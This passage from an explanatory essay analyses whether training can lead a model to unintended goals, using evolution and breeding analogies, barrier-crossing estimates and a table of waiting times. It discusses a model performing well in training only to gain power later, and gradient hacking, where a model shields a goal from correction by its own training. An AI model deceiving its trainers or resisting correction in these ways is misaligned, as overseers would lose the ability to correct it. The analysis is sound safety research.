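If two small changes to the weights, a and b, each raise the loss, making both together also raises it, because their effects on the loss approximately add. The benefit of combining them comes only from the product of a and b, which is negligible when both are small. If both slopes are zero, the gradient gives no direction. Changing the weights together helps where a downhill direction already exists, as in Gao's example, but a locally disfavored goal has no such direction.

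### What evolution can tell us about training

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to warn that training a model for one result may leave it with different aims. Natural selection favored genes that spread, yet people who understand this still use contraception. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* makes the related argument that a search proceeding in small steps keeps the first aim that works reasonably well. Evolution could not have given early animals the aim of spreading their genes, because their brains could not represent the idea of a gene. It gave them desires that usually had the same effect.

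Critics of the analogy propose selective breeding as a closer comparison. Breeders choose the traits they want and the conditions in which the animals live, much as developers choose training data and rewards. Dogs have become friendlier to people than wolves are, and the fact that dogs don't try to maximize their number of descendants hardly makes this a failure. The critics add that training is more precise than breeding because it adjusts the weights directly instead of waiting for a useful mutation. Language models can also already represent ideas such as honesty and human welfare.

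Others reply that a model can represent an idea without acting on it, that faster feedback does not remove unintended side effects, and that developers can only correct the problems they notice. Even a friendly dog might not create a world that people would want if it became far more intelligent than they are. Some also think that learning in the brain is a closer comparison than breeding, since brains and networks both change during experience. But developers can choose a network's rewards, while the brain's basic rewards are largely fixed.

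For barrier crossing, the most useful part of the breeding comparison is the breeder's control over selection. A breeder can keep animals that would do badly in the wild and cross them until a desired combination appears, which removes the valley the population would otherwise have to cross. Developers can likewise reward intermediate stages, as Lubana and colleagues did by adding terms to the loss. Developers who reward an intermediate stage by mistake can open a downhill route to a goal they don't want. The comparison doesn't show how often training crosses a barrier when the loss stays the same.

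### Worse intermediates and a second required change

An unintended goal might lower the loss once complete but raise it while only some of its parts are in place. Kramers' formula can be used to estimate roughly how much longer the wait is when the goal requires a second change. For the wait when one change is enough, we can use the average of 1.4 million steps from the earlier example, which had a temperature D of 0.01 and a barrier of 0.1.

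Now suppose that the loss falls only after a second change, which requires another climb of 0.1. Between the two climbs, the weights can rest in a shallow minimum whose loss is δ above the starting point. From there, the climb back is lower than the climb forward by δ, so for every time the weights go forward, they go back exp(δ/D) times. They therefore have to make the first climb 1 + exp(δ/D) times on average, and the time spent in the shallow minimum adds one more wait. The total is longer than the wait for a single change by a factor of

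2 + exp(δ/D).

| Loss at the halfway point, above the start | Increase in the wait | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times | 4.2 million |
| 0.01 | 4.7 times | 6.5 million |
| 0.03 | 22 times | 31 million |
| 0.05 | 150 times | 208 million |
| No halfway minimum, one climb of 0.2 | 22,000 times | 30 billion |

A second change may therefore add little difficulty or make the crossing practically impossible, depending on whether the weights can stay at the intermediate point. In the earlier population of a million, requiring one more mutation made the wait about ten times longer when the intermediates were neutral and 10,000 times longer when they were harmful.

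The estimate assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that the learning rate stays constant throughout the wait. It also assumes that all the minima and crests have the same curvature, that there is only one route and that the weights never return from the final state. Real training violates several of these assumptions. If a half-built mechanism has no effect on the output, its weights receive no minibatch noise, and the wait could be endless. But 150 equally good routes would cancel a 150-fold increase in the wait. High dimension can help by adding routes, but only if they lead to the same goal and their passes aren't much narrower than the basin.

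A large step could avoid the wait, but only if the slope at the start pointed roughly toward the right combination, which would be unlikely when each part alone raises the loss. Training could more plausibly reach the combination by turning toward it early, before there is a barrier to climb.

### Neutral intermediates and goals that drift

The objection that training penalizes each part doesn't apply when the intermediate stages leave the loss unchanged. The loss also stays the same when two goals lead to the same behavior in training, as with the coin at the end of the level. No barrier keeps the network from moving away from the intended goal, so the outcome depends on what the network learns first and which solution is easier to build.

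Carlsmith discusses a special case of this. If a model performs well only to gain power later, its behavior in training no longer depends on what the power is for. Its final goal could then "float around", changing from one version to another without affecting the loss. Carlsmith first heard this objection from Katja Grace. Such changes could defeat the model's plan, because performing well would not preserve the goal it was meant to protect.

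This differs somewhat from genetic drift, because minibatch noise does not act on a weight that has no effect on the training examples. A goal that affects nothing in training would change mainly because its weights also serve other functions, or because of a penalty on large weights. Unlike drift, the penalty consistently pushes in one direction, shrinking weights that don't help lower the loss. Such a goal may therefore fade before it becomes part of anything useful.

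### Keeping a goal with a higher loss

If the completed goal has a higher loss than the starting point, training must reach it and remain there. With the same barrier of 0.1 and a new minimum 0.05 above the old one, the climb back is only 0.05. Under uniform noise, the weights need 1.4 million steps on average to enter the new basin but only about 9,300 to leave it, so over a long run they spend less than 1 per cent of the time in the new basin.

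Halving the learning rate while the weights are in the higher basin could trap them there, because the average wait to leave rises to 2.8 million steps. But only about one run in 150 would be in that basin at a randomly chosen moment late in training. If the unwanted goal lies in the flatter basin, noise that is weaker in flat regions could keep many more runs in the higher basin, as it did in the raised bowl. The theory gives no reason to think an unwanted goal is more likely than a wanted one to lie in a flat basin.

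Another proposal is that a model could keep a goal that raises its loss by influencing its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. Conjecture's *gradient hacking is extremely difficult* argues that in supervised training on independent examples, a component that does this probably could not form or last under ideal gradient descent. Gradient descent adjusts every weight according to that weight's effect on the loss, including the weights of any mechanism meant to protect the component. Training will therefore weaken a component that raises the loss if weakening it slightly would lower the loss.

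Those who think this is possible suggest a mechanism with two parts, each of which makes the network fail under a rare condition. While both parts are present, removing either one changes almost nothing, so the gradient on each is close to zero. This could slow the mechanism's removal, but it does not explain how both parts arose. If the rare condition never occurs in training, there is no gradient against the behavior, so the protection is unnecessary.
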